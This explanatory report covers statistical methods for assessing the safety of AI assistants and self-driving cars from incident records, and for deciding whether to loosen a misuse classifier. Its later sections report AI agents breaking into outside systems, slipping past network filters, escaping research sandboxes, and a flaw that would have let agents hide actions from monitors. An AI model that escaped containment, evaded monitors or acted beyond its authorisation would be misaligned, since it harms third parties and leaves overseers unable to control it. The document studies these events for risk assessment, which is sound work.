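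IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only if both the system and its conditions of use are identical. Under that rule, the company could not count any of its 40 million sessions after an update. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) acknowledge in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* that such a rule could be criticized as too strict, because small changes rarely make a system radically less reliable. But counting the whole record assumes that nothing important has changed. The methods below use the old record but give it less weight.

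### Conservative Bayesian inference

The gamma prior in the earlier forecasts gives a weight to every possible incident rate, which is more detail than most engineers can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only a few beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

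Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. It works like this:

1. The engineers choose the rate p that they need to beat and a stricter goal ε. They state their confidence θ that the car already meets the goal. In the paper's example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundred times lower, and θ is 90%. This confidence has to come from evidence gathered before road testing, such as simulations and checks of a simple backup system that can stop the car.
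2. They find the prior that fits these beliefs but gives the claim the least support. For a record without deaths, that prior puts a weight of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. A car just above p fails the requirement, but its record is as hard as possible to tell from that of a safe car.
3. They update this prior on n miles without a death. The chance of such a record is about e^(−εn) for a car that meets the goal and e^(−pn) for one that just fails the requirement. The lowest confidence consistent with their beliefs is therefore

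θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

4. They solve for the n that brings this to 95%. A confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1, so n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε), or 69 million miles.

The result depends heavily on θ:

| Method | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| RAND's calculation, with no prior beliefs | 275 million |
| Conservative inference, 90% confident in the goal | 69 million |
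| Conservative inference, 10% confident in the goal | 476 million |

The whole saving comes from the 90% belief, so a developer needs to justify that belief before claiming the saving. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders that safety assessments made before operation can be badly wrong.

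If the company with the assistant were 90% confident that its new model causes less than one incident per billion sessions, it would need only 7.5 million sessions without an incident, which would take less than two months. But the old model's rate was a hundred times that goal, so the company would need a very good reason for such confidence. If it were only 10% confident, it would need 52 million sessions, or 13 months. If it were 90% confident of meeting a more modest goal of one incident per 20 million sessions, it would need 15 million sessions, or nearly four months. However long the test runs, this method can't support a claim that the rate is below the goal, because the company's stated beliefs give no grounds for one.

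The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and equally likely throughout the record. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* drops the independence assumption.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives examples in which confidence rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. This happens because a sceptic can more easily attribute a longer failure-free record to a long spell of easy conditions. The paper finds an exception for systems simple enough to be fault-free, such as a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% sure has no faults, but nobody could make that claim about a large language model.

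### When the record contains incidents

A single failure greatly increases the mileage the method requires. After one death, a developer who starts with a flat prior needs 1.15 billion miles to show that a car causes fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate that conservative inference, with 90% confidence in the goal, requires 3.88 billion. After a death, the worst-case prior is one in which a car that meets the goal would be almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

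The details recorded about each failure also matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that decides whether to override a car's driving software. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed. The missing detail makes no difference if there are no failures, but after one failure it can make the evidence look far too good. In one example, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An analysis that distinguishes the two types of failure then requires about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignores the types.

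The size of that gap depends on an extreme assumption, that either type of failure could be as rare as one in 10^15 decisions. But in other cases too, an analyst can make cautious assumptions about incomplete data and still be too optimistic. If the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. The company can avoid having to do this by recording whether each of its four incidents came from misuse or a malfunction, and whether the classifier missed it. Without those details, it can't tell which incidents a new classifier would have prevented.

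### How much of the old record counts

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to cover a new version of the software and the same car in a new city. The second case matters in practice for Waymo, which by early 2026 had opened its robotaxi service in 10 US cities and was planning to launch in London, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026).

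The engineers now state one more belief, their confidence φ that the failure rate after the change is no higher than before. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to prove it as safe as human drivers. The table shows how much further the new version must drive to prove the same. The last column applies the same beliefs to an assistant with 7.5 million incident-free sessions and a required rate of one incident per 10 million:

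| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further sessions without an incident |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 2 million |
| 80% | 170 million | 19 million |

At 12 million sessions a quarter, a 1% doubt requires about two more weeks of operation for the assistant, and a 20% doubt requires nearly five more months.

The new version needs 170 million miles, when the old one needed only 69 million, because the engineers were 90% confident that the old version met the strict goal but have stated no such belief about the new one. They believe only that it is probably no worse than the old version. Salako and colleagues find that confidence that both versions meet the goal noticeably strengthens the claim, provided the engineers have evidence for it.

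A very long clean record for the old system can weaken the claim about the new one. In examples by Salako and colleagues with 95% confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, the old record helps most at around 460 to 530 million miles. Beyond that, more clean miles reduce confidence in the new system. This happens because the stated beliefs allow for the old system being nearly perfect while the new one narrowly fails the requirement, and each additional clean mile makes it more likely that the old system is nearly perfect. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable, and they treat it as a sign that the engineers may have relevant knowledge they haven't yet stated.

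They also examine what could justify the claim that a new system is no worse, and what doubt would remain:

| Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|
| Engineers built the replacement with better methods | A good process sometimes produces a bad system |
| They fixed known defects | Fixes can introduce new defects |
| They added an independent safety monitor | In rare cases, an addition makes failures more likely |
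| They tested it in harsher conditions than it will meet in use | They may have misjudged which conditions are harsh |
| An existing product moves to an easier environment | It may still prove less reliable there, possibly much less |

Adding a monitor gives the strongest argument for reusing the old safety record, because the monitor can stop some of the old failures and should add none. If it adds none, the new system is at least as safe as the old one, whatever the old system's failure rate.

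*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) includes an example in which only the environment changes. A car has driven in a city in autumn and winter, and its developer wants to show that its failure rate in spring and summer will be below one in 1,000. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter scenarios and 9% of the summer ones. The researchers use this difference to support 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They also assume 80% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in each season.

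After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in the claim is 84% with no winter record and 90% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, a ratio of roughly eight to one, and each further winter scenario adds less. The 90% also depends on a judgment about how probable it is that summer is easier, because the shares of difficult situations show only that it probably is. The researchers leave software updates to future work, so the company can't use their ratio to work out how much its old sessions should count for a new model.

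### Building confidence in stages

A developer can also limit the risk by starting with limited use and expanding it in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further operation an accident-free record justifies. Their simplest case is a vehicle with a narrow task in a controlled place, such as a truck in a mine. If its engineers are 92% sure that its self-driving system has no fault that could ever cause an accident, they can be 95% confident of no accident over a further period up to five times as long as the record so far. The paper calls this period the confidence horizon. The calculation allows for the worst remaining possibility, a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon.

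With a fixed number of vehicles, two months without an accident justify another ten. A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the horizon falls from five times the elapsed time to

√(5 + 1) − 1 = 1.45 times

In one example, five pilot vehicles run for two years, and then the factory adds ten a month. The horizon drops from ten years to about ten months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

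Use of software can grow much faster than a fleet of trucks. If the company ran a pilot of 100,000 sessions and could justify applying the results to the same fivefold horizon, the next 500,000 sessions would take less than four days at normal use. The company should therefore set the stages by number of sessions rather than by weeks.

Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to be very confident that a car's system is faultless on public roads, so they instead assume 80% confidence that accidents are rarer than one per 100 million kilometres. They also require a 90% chance of no accident in the next stage. Each stage can then include up to three times as much driving as the whole record before it. For example, one car could drive for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. This works only for about the first 100 vehicle-months, when cars that met the limit would have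 about a 1% chance of an accident in total.

The company's assistant doesn't fit even this version. At its past rate, a million sessions have a 9.5% chance of a serious incident, so no pilot could justify promising a quarter without one. A pilot can still catch a much worse model. In 400,000 sessions, a tenth of a month's use, a model with 100 times the old rate would have a 98% chance of causing at least one serious incident. A model with twice the old rate would have only an 8% chance, so a pilot without incidents would be almost no evidence that the rate hadn't doubled.

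The pilot also has to resemble later use. Bishop and colleagues point out that a single test vehicle can't sample every region where a fleet will drive. Similarly, a pilot with trusted corporate customers would include few of the people most likely to misuse the assistant.

Their formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same, so if a product changes often, the formula applies only between updates, unless the developer can show that the updates don't reduce safety. A single accident also removes all the confidence the method has built. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable at the start, when an accident would be alarming, but inadequate later, because even an acceptably safe car will eventually have an accident.

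### Is a new AI model no worse than the old one?

A developer can reasonably believe that a self-driving car is no less safe after a narrow change, because the car still has the same task, the developer can rerun old scenarios in a simulator, and the emergency braking can stay as it was. That belief is harder to defend if the car moves from Phoenix to London, where traffic drives on the other side of the road.

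Human safety drivers have had to take over from self-driving cars less and less often, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this trend doesn't mean every update is an improvement. A forecast based on the trend would miss a bad update until the next failure. The number of takeovers is also a poor measure of safety, because drivers who trust the car more may be less likely to intervene when they should.

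These researchers developed their methods for vehicles and nuclear protection systems, so applying them to general-purpose AI is an extrapolation. The belief that a system is no worse after a change is much weaker for general-purpose AI, because new tools make new kinds of incident possible, customers give a better model longer tasks and more permissions, and attackers have more to gain from misusing it.

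The comparison by Williams and colleagues supports this doubt. Four of the five kinds of failure listed earlier for GPT-5.4 were more common in real use than with the previous model. Those five are a selection, but the increases make it hard to defend 90% confidence that a new model is no worse in any respect.

Even a modest doubt can dominate the estimate. Strigini (2025) describes a claimed failure probability of one in 10 million, with a 10% chance that the claim is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall probability is then about one in 1,000. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company's new model keeps the old rate and a 10% chance that its rate is 100 times higher. In a quarter with 12 million sessions, the expected number of incidents rises from 1.2 to 13, but the chance of at least one rises only from 70% to 73%, so a company that looked only at that chance would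 miss most of the added risk.

If the company divides its record by task, it could justify reusing part of it. If the new model translates documents in the same way for the same customers, the old translation sessions are still relevant, but sessions with the new browser need a separate record. Replaying old conversations through both models would test whether the new model is worse at the old tasks, but it wouldn't test performance on new tasks.

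An independent filter added to an unchanged model is the closest equivalent of the car's safety monitor. If the filter can only block answers, it should prevent some incidents and cause few new ones. This argument fails if the company also changes the model. Harsh tests are weaker evidence for AI than for machines, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

The company could estimate φ from its history of updates. If it had made ten comparable updates and none had raised the incident rate, Laplace's rule would give a 92% chance that the next one won't either. The assistant with the clean record in the earlier table would then still need 11 million incident-free sessions, which would take nearly three months. To reach 99%, the company would need 98 such updates in a row. It would also struggle to know whether any of them had made the assistant worse, because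 so few incidents would follow each one.

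## Deciding whether to relax a safeguard

The decision to loosen the classifier depends on how dangerous the assistant would be without it. Supporters can cite the company's record of only four serious incidents in 40 million sessions, but the classifier was running throughout, so the record includes only the incidents it failed to stop.

If the classifier stops a share b of the incidents that would otherwise happen, then

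rate without the classifier = rate with the classifier / (1 − b)

An effective safeguard looks unnecessary because few incidents happen while it is in place. If the incident rate stays constant, the company expects 0.5 incidents next quarter with the classifier running. Removing the classifier would raise that number to 2.5 if it stops 80% of would-be incidents, or to 10 if it stops 95%.

### Estimating the rate without the safeguard

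The classifier's log of blocked requests can be used to make a first estimate of how many serious incidents the classifier prevented. Suppose it blocked 40,000 requests last quarter. Staff read a random sample of 400 and judge eight of them dangerous, which suggests that about 800 of the blocked requests were dangerous. If one in 400 dangerous requests would have led to a serious incident, the classifier prevented about two.

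The sample contains only eight dangerous requests, so the 95% range for prevented incidents is wide, from 0.9 to 3.9. The range also assumes that the figure of one in 400 is correct, but that figure is a guess, because nobody can observe what a blocked request would have led to. The log can understate the danger by omitting people who never try because they expect a refusal, and the further requests a misuser would have sent after getting a useful answer. It can also overstate the danger, because one person may send the same request 50 times, and someone the classifier blocks may get the answer from another company's product and cause the incident anyway.

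A trial gives more direct evidence. The company could switch the classifier off for a random 5% of accounts and compare them with the rest. If the whole product has 2.5 incidents a quarter, the company would expect 0.125 a quarter in the trial group, so a one-quarter trial would have an 88% chance of producing none. The company would therefore have to count something more common, such as dangerous answers, and assume that these lead to serious incidents at a steady rate. A short trial may also end before misusers learn that the classifier is off.

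In a trial of relaxing a safeguard, which users are included matters as much as how many. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without bioweapon filters for eleven months, in effect an accidental trial, and the company found no clearly concerning misuse. But this is limited evidence about other users, because hired contractors are not the people the filters are meant to stop.

A safer kind of trial keeps the current classifier in force and runs the looser one alongside it without acting on its decisions. Staff then read the requests that only the current classifier blocks. This exposes nobody to extra risk, but it can't show how users would behave once they got answers.

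The company can also test the safeguard by having people attack it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of 79%. Incidents may fall by less, because real attackers can drop the methods that fail and repeat the ones that work.

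Tests can miss a problem altogether. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed when they broke into other organisations' systems. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution.

### The decision under two rates

Assume that the classifier stops 80% of would-be incidents. It costs the company and its users 3 units a quarter in refused legitimate requests, and an average serious incident costs 1 unit. The simplest choice is between keeping the classifier and removing it for the next quarter:

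| | Constant rate | Rate doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents with the classifier | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| Expected incidents without it | 2.5 | 6.15 |
| Incidents added by removing it | 2 | 4.9 |
| Cost of keeping it | 3 units | 3 units |
| Better choice | Remove it | Keep it |

Removing the classifier saves 1 unit on average if the incident rate is constant, but loses 1.9 if the rate is growing. The company's four incidents are compatible with both assumptions, so they can support either removing the classifier or keeping it.

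If p is the probability that the growing rate is right, removing the classifier breaks even when

2(1 − p) + 4.92p = 3

which gives p = 34%. Above that, the company should keep the classifier. It can therefore think a constant rate is nearly twice as likely as a growing one and still be right not to remove it.

The dates of the four incidents are 1.7 times as likely under the growing rate as under the constant one, so anyone who gave growth more than a 23% chance before seeing the dates should now give it more than 34%. The earlier average over four models leads to the same decision. Its expected count was 0.97, so removing the classifier would add about 3.9 incidents.

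This calculation uses the expected number of incidents rather than the chance of at least one, because a fifth incident in a quarter does as much harm as the first.

Growth in use alone doesn't necessarily change the decision, because refusals grow with use too. In the second year, the assistant averaged 7.5 million sessions and 0.75 incidents a quarter, so removing the classifier would have added 3 incidents. If the 3 units for the burden of refusals also refer to that level of use, the burden equals the harm from the added incidents. With 12 million sessions, both would rise to 4.8. The case for keeping the classifier gets stronger if the risk per session rises, and weaker if a larger share of refusals falls on legitimate users.

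The share of would-be incidents the classifier stops, put at 80% here, matters as much as the growth rate. The company should keep the classifier if that share is above 86% under the constant rate, or above 71% under the growing rate. Few companies could measure a classifier's effect on real incidents precisely enough to tell 71% from 86%.

### Severe and irreversible harm

If each incident costs more than 1.5 units, the company should keep the classifier under either rate. If each costs less than 0.61 units, it should remove the classifier under either rate. Between those values, the decision depends on which rate is right.

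But the average harm per incident is hard to estimate when a few incidents cause most of the harm. Suppose 99 incidents in 100 cause 1 unit of harm and the other causes 200. The average is 2.99 units, so removing the classifier would add about 6 units of harm even at the constant rate. Yet there is a 96% chance that all four of the company's incidents would cause only 1 unit each, and the company would then estimate the average as 1.

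A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an incident costs more than x is

P(cost > x) = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest possible cost and a lower α means a heavier tail. With m = 0.5 and α = 2, the median incident costs 0.7 units and the average is 1. With α = 1.2, the median rises only to 0.9, but the average triples to 3. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless something limits the damage. Four incidents can't distinguish these cases, so the company has to draw on evidence about how bad an incident could become. It should also count harm to other people that exceeds what it could ever pay. Bankruptcy limits the company's loss, not the damage.

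A cautious experiment is more attractive if the company can reverse it. Removing the classifier for one month would gain 0.33 units on average under the constant rate and lose 0.64 under the growing one. If the company can switch the classifier back on, a mistaken removal does much less harm than a permanent one would. But switching it back on only prevents new incidents. If the assistant has given someone instructions for making a weapon, that person still has them. Loosening a safeguard against this kind of harm therefore requires much stronger evidence.

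### The case for relaxing

The 3 units represent more than inconvenience. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. It expected the safeguards at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks are increasing.

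A safeguard can cause incidents as well as prevent them. If a refusal leaves a hospital's software unrepaired and criminals then break in, that harm counts against the classifier. Suppose refusals lead to one extra such incident each quarter. The classifier's downside is then 4 units, and keeping it is justified only if the growing rate has at least a 68% chance of being right, twice the previous threshold. The company won't find these incidents in its own record because they happen elsewhere.

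Delay also has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing its research environments caused great cost and delays to frontier research. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A pause can also delay safety work, so OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to the new environments first.

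More protection isn't always worth the disruption it causes. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler doubts that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would be worthwhile, because research teams would have to work at data centres around the world.

These arguments are strongest for changes that remove many refusals and little protection. Suppose a looser setting stops 70% of would-be incidents instead of 80% and costs 1 unit a quarter instead of 3:

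| | Constant rate | Rate doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents added by the looser setting | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Refusal cost saved | 2 units | 2 units |

The company should choose this setting over the current one under either rate. Even if the rate is growing, the looser setting is better as long as it stops at least 48% of would-be incidents. Anthropic described its August change to Fable 5's biology classifier as this kind of improvement. The company in the example should look for such a setting before debating whether to remove the classifier altogether.

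### How long a quiet period has to be

A few weeks without an incident is weak evidence that a change was safe. At the assistant's old rate of one incident every six months, two weeks pass without an incident 93% of the time. By the rule of three, the chance of seeing no incidents at that rate falls to 5% only after about 18 months.

Higher rates reveal themselves sooner. The table treats each rate as steady over the period:

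| Situation | Incidents a month | Chance of two quiet weeks | Quiet time that would be a 5% event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on, constant rate | 0.17 | 93% | 18 months |
| Classifier off, constant rate | 0.83 | 68% | 3.6 months |
| Classifier off, growing rate | 2.05 | 39% | 1.5 months |

Two weeks without an incident after removing the classifier would therefore be unsurprising even if the incident rate had risen fivefold. Eighteen months without an incident while the classifier was on would suggest that the assistant had become safer with that protection, but would be little evidence of how safe it is without it.

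Incidents may also have happened during the quiet period but not yet been reported. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. During that time, anyone counting incidents from the agency's reports would have missed this one. A company should allow for the usual reporting delay before counting a period as quiet.

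### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Developers need a way to estimate the danger without waiting for incidents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method for a hypothetical AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Here the limit is a threshold T for expected large-scale harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year.

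The researchers focus on novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They proceed in three steps:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Hired testers, the red team, try to get the protected assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how much time this takes. It tests account bans separately and adds the time they would cost a misuser.
2. Experts estimate how many novices attempt serious harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success causes.
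3. The developer combines these estimates to compare the risk with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one.

If a is the number of attempts a year, D the average damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of time that novices will spend and p(t) the chance of success after time t, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The increase in risk from the protected assistant is R for that assistant minus R with no assistant. Safeguards lower R by making each attempt take longer. If a novice needs r requests and can send Q a day, the work takes r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

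p(protected, after r/Q + E(r) days) = p(unprotected, after r/Q days)

Suppose a misuser needs 30 days to succeed with an unprotected assistant and 90 with a protected one. If 20% of misusers would spend 30 days but only 4% would spend 90, the safeguards prevent 80% of successful attempts. The company could arrive at its 80% figure this way, but the result depends on how long misusers would keep trying, and nobody has surveyed them. If 10% would spend 90 days, the same safeguards prevent only half.

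Clymer and colleagues then add three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below T, keeps testing the safeguards after release, and corrects any deployment whose risk is heading above T within one month. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests that rewards for people who report jailbreaks could provide part of this continuing evidence.

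To check whether a month is fast enough, the researchers simulated the sudden failure of every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed T because misusers needed time to complete their attempts, so the developer would have had time to restrict access. Both periods depend on the assumptions, and the researchers call the one-month period arbitrary. A month would be too slow if a misuser could cause large-scale harm within days, a case the researchers leave as an open problem.

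Deliberately removing a safeguard is much like having it fail. The simulation suggests that the first months afterwards can be quiet even when the risk is rising and will exceed the threshold. The delay could also be shorter than simulated, because the researchers assume that a new jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, while a company that announces looser rules may attract more people who do.

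The safety case assumes that the developer will maintain or improve its safeguards, so a developer that loosens one has to make the argument again. It can repeat the tests with the looser safeguard, recalculate R and compare the result with the same threshold. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They recommend cautious assumptions but warn that excessive caution would "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The model is most useful for finding which assumption, if changed, would reverse the decision, and the developer should gather more evidence about that assumption.

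### Relaxing in stages

The company should set its threshold before it sees any results. Otherwise, supporters and opponents of removing the classifier could each choose a threshold that favors their side. With the costs in the example, removing the classifier is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 3 incidents a quarter. Since the classifier stops 80% of would-be incidents, the threshold for the incident rate without it is 3/0.8, or 3.75 a quarter.

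Developers seldom publish such limits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. The researchers recommend setting thresholds in pairs, so that when a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another, and the company pauses if the safeguards can't meet that level. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may act more or less cautiously than its score suggests.

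The company can then loosen the classifier for a small, random group of accounts and expand the group in steps. If the growing rate is right, removing the classifier for everyone would lead to about two incidents a month, while removing it for 10% of accounts would lead to about 0.2 a month in that group.

#### A sequential test

During each stage, the company will want to check the results often, but ordinary tests aren't designed for repeated checks. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when used once does so about 14% of the time if the company applies it after each of five equal batches of data. A sequential test sets its limits so that the company can check at any time without raising the false-alarm rate.

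The company can compare a tolerable rate λ₀ with a dangerous one λ₁. After x incidents in time t, it calculates

L = x ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)t

Each incident raises L, and each quiet day lowers it. With a 10% limit on each kind of error, the company restores the classifier if L reaches ln 9, or 2.2, and accepts the tolerable rate if L falls to −2.2. For the example, λ₀ is 2.5 a quarter and λ₁ is 6.15. If the company removed the classifier for everyone, the rule would be:

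| Serious incidents so far | Restore the classifier if they happen within | Accept the tolerable rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not yet possible | 7.8 weeks |
| 1 | Not yet possible | 11.0 weeks |
| 2 | Not yet possible | 14.2 weeks |
| 3 | 1.8 weeks | 17.4 weeks |
| 4 | 5.0 weeks | 20.6 weeks |

No company should wait for three serious incidents before it reacts, and a trial on a few accounts would take too long anyway. With 10% of accounts, the test would take about three years on average if serious incidents occurred at the tolerable rate. Counting more frequent events would shorten it. If reviewers find 20 dangerous answers for every serious incident, the same test on those answers would take about two months. This assumes that the ratio stays at 20 when the classifier is off, which the company should check against any serious incidents that happen.

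#### Rollback and delay

The sequential test is too slow to be the only trigger for restoring the classifier. The company should also write down events that end the trial at once, such as a serious incident in the trial group, a jailbreak that starts spreading, or a failure of the monitoring system. It also has to decide who can end the trial and what happens if the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's August rules for training are a useful model. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

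If a stage lasts four weeks and reports take six weeks to arrive, no incidents will have been reported when the stage ends, however dangerous the change is. The company should wait for most reports to arrive before it expands the trial. When choosing the size of each stage, it should also count the incidents that can happen before anyone notices the first one. With the classifier off for everyone, a month's delay would allow another 0.8 incidents under the constant rate and two under the growing one.

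### OpenAI's restart in August

OpenAI faced this decision after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work and let some resume under tighter controls. It also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release.

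OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, then restarted it under new safety and security requirements while some smaller experiments remained paused. To support this staged restart, OpenAI published more evidence than the number of days without an incident. In tests modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack.

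The evidence had gaps. Zero attempts in 100 tests would be consistent with a rate of up to 3%, and a model may behave differently in situations nobody thought to test. OpenAI also didn't state a level of risk at which it would restart. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a model with critical capabilities, even during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. An outsider can tell from this who decides, but can't predict what they will decide.

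### The pause after 20 September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. This may not have been the same run. According to Tom's Hardware, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

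Detection worked well, but a forecast that assumed the run would stop at detection would have underestimated the exposure by a factor of about nine. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response to a safeguard failure before release, and this incident supports that advice. A company that relies on restoring its classifier should first switch it off and on again in a drill.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and the use of its most capable models with tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident in "additional safeguards and alignment improvements", but again gave no measurable threshold. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning that include live monitoring and automatically pausing a run. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said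 it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The pause provided no evidence about the incident rate, because work that has stopped can't cause incidents. The evidence had to come from tests, in which OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

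Finding and fixing flaws makes a system safer, but it also suggests that others remain. A second attack that found no flaws in the repaired system would be more useful evidence. OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. There may still be routes that are difficult to exploit or that agents could not use without being seen. Stopping a visible escape depends on the shutdown system, which failed in September and which OpenAI says it has improved.

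OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them a stored collection of web pages instead. This narrower safeguard replaces a complete stop, and is a sensible compromise if most of the danger comes from the internet connection. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify" wider access, but that OpenAI didn't describe those safeguards. OpenAI therefore has no public threshold for the next relaxation either.

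OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the disclosure, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified this. OpenAI's claim about hidden escapes relies on its monitors, so independent checks of the repairs would be especially valuable.

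Even good evidence about training would not be enough to decide whether to loosen safeguards for customers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training and that researchers use them in settings that differ from customers'. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats research, internal use and public release separately.

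### Anthropic's partial resumption

Anthropic also resumed work in stages. After disclosing its models' break-ins on 30 July, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its own tests for a shorter time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train.

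According to Reuters, the outside tests had resumed with new safeguards by 31 August. Most reinforcement learning had resumed too, but OODA Loop reports that some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring tools. Those conditions are more specific than a general promise of confidence, and they let low-risk work continue while the company examined the rest. But they are not risk thresholds, because reviewers can approve any level of risk they find acceptable.

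Anthropic had good reason to keep the riskier environments closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the break-ins happened in tests deliberately run without cyber safeguards. They showed how the models could behave without that protection, though only in unusual conditions. Anthropic later judged that its audits had missed the problem, so a clean test result is weaker grounds for reopening an environment. The company also expects monitoring to become harder as models advance, so a review that justified reopening an environment for one model may not justify using that environment for the next.
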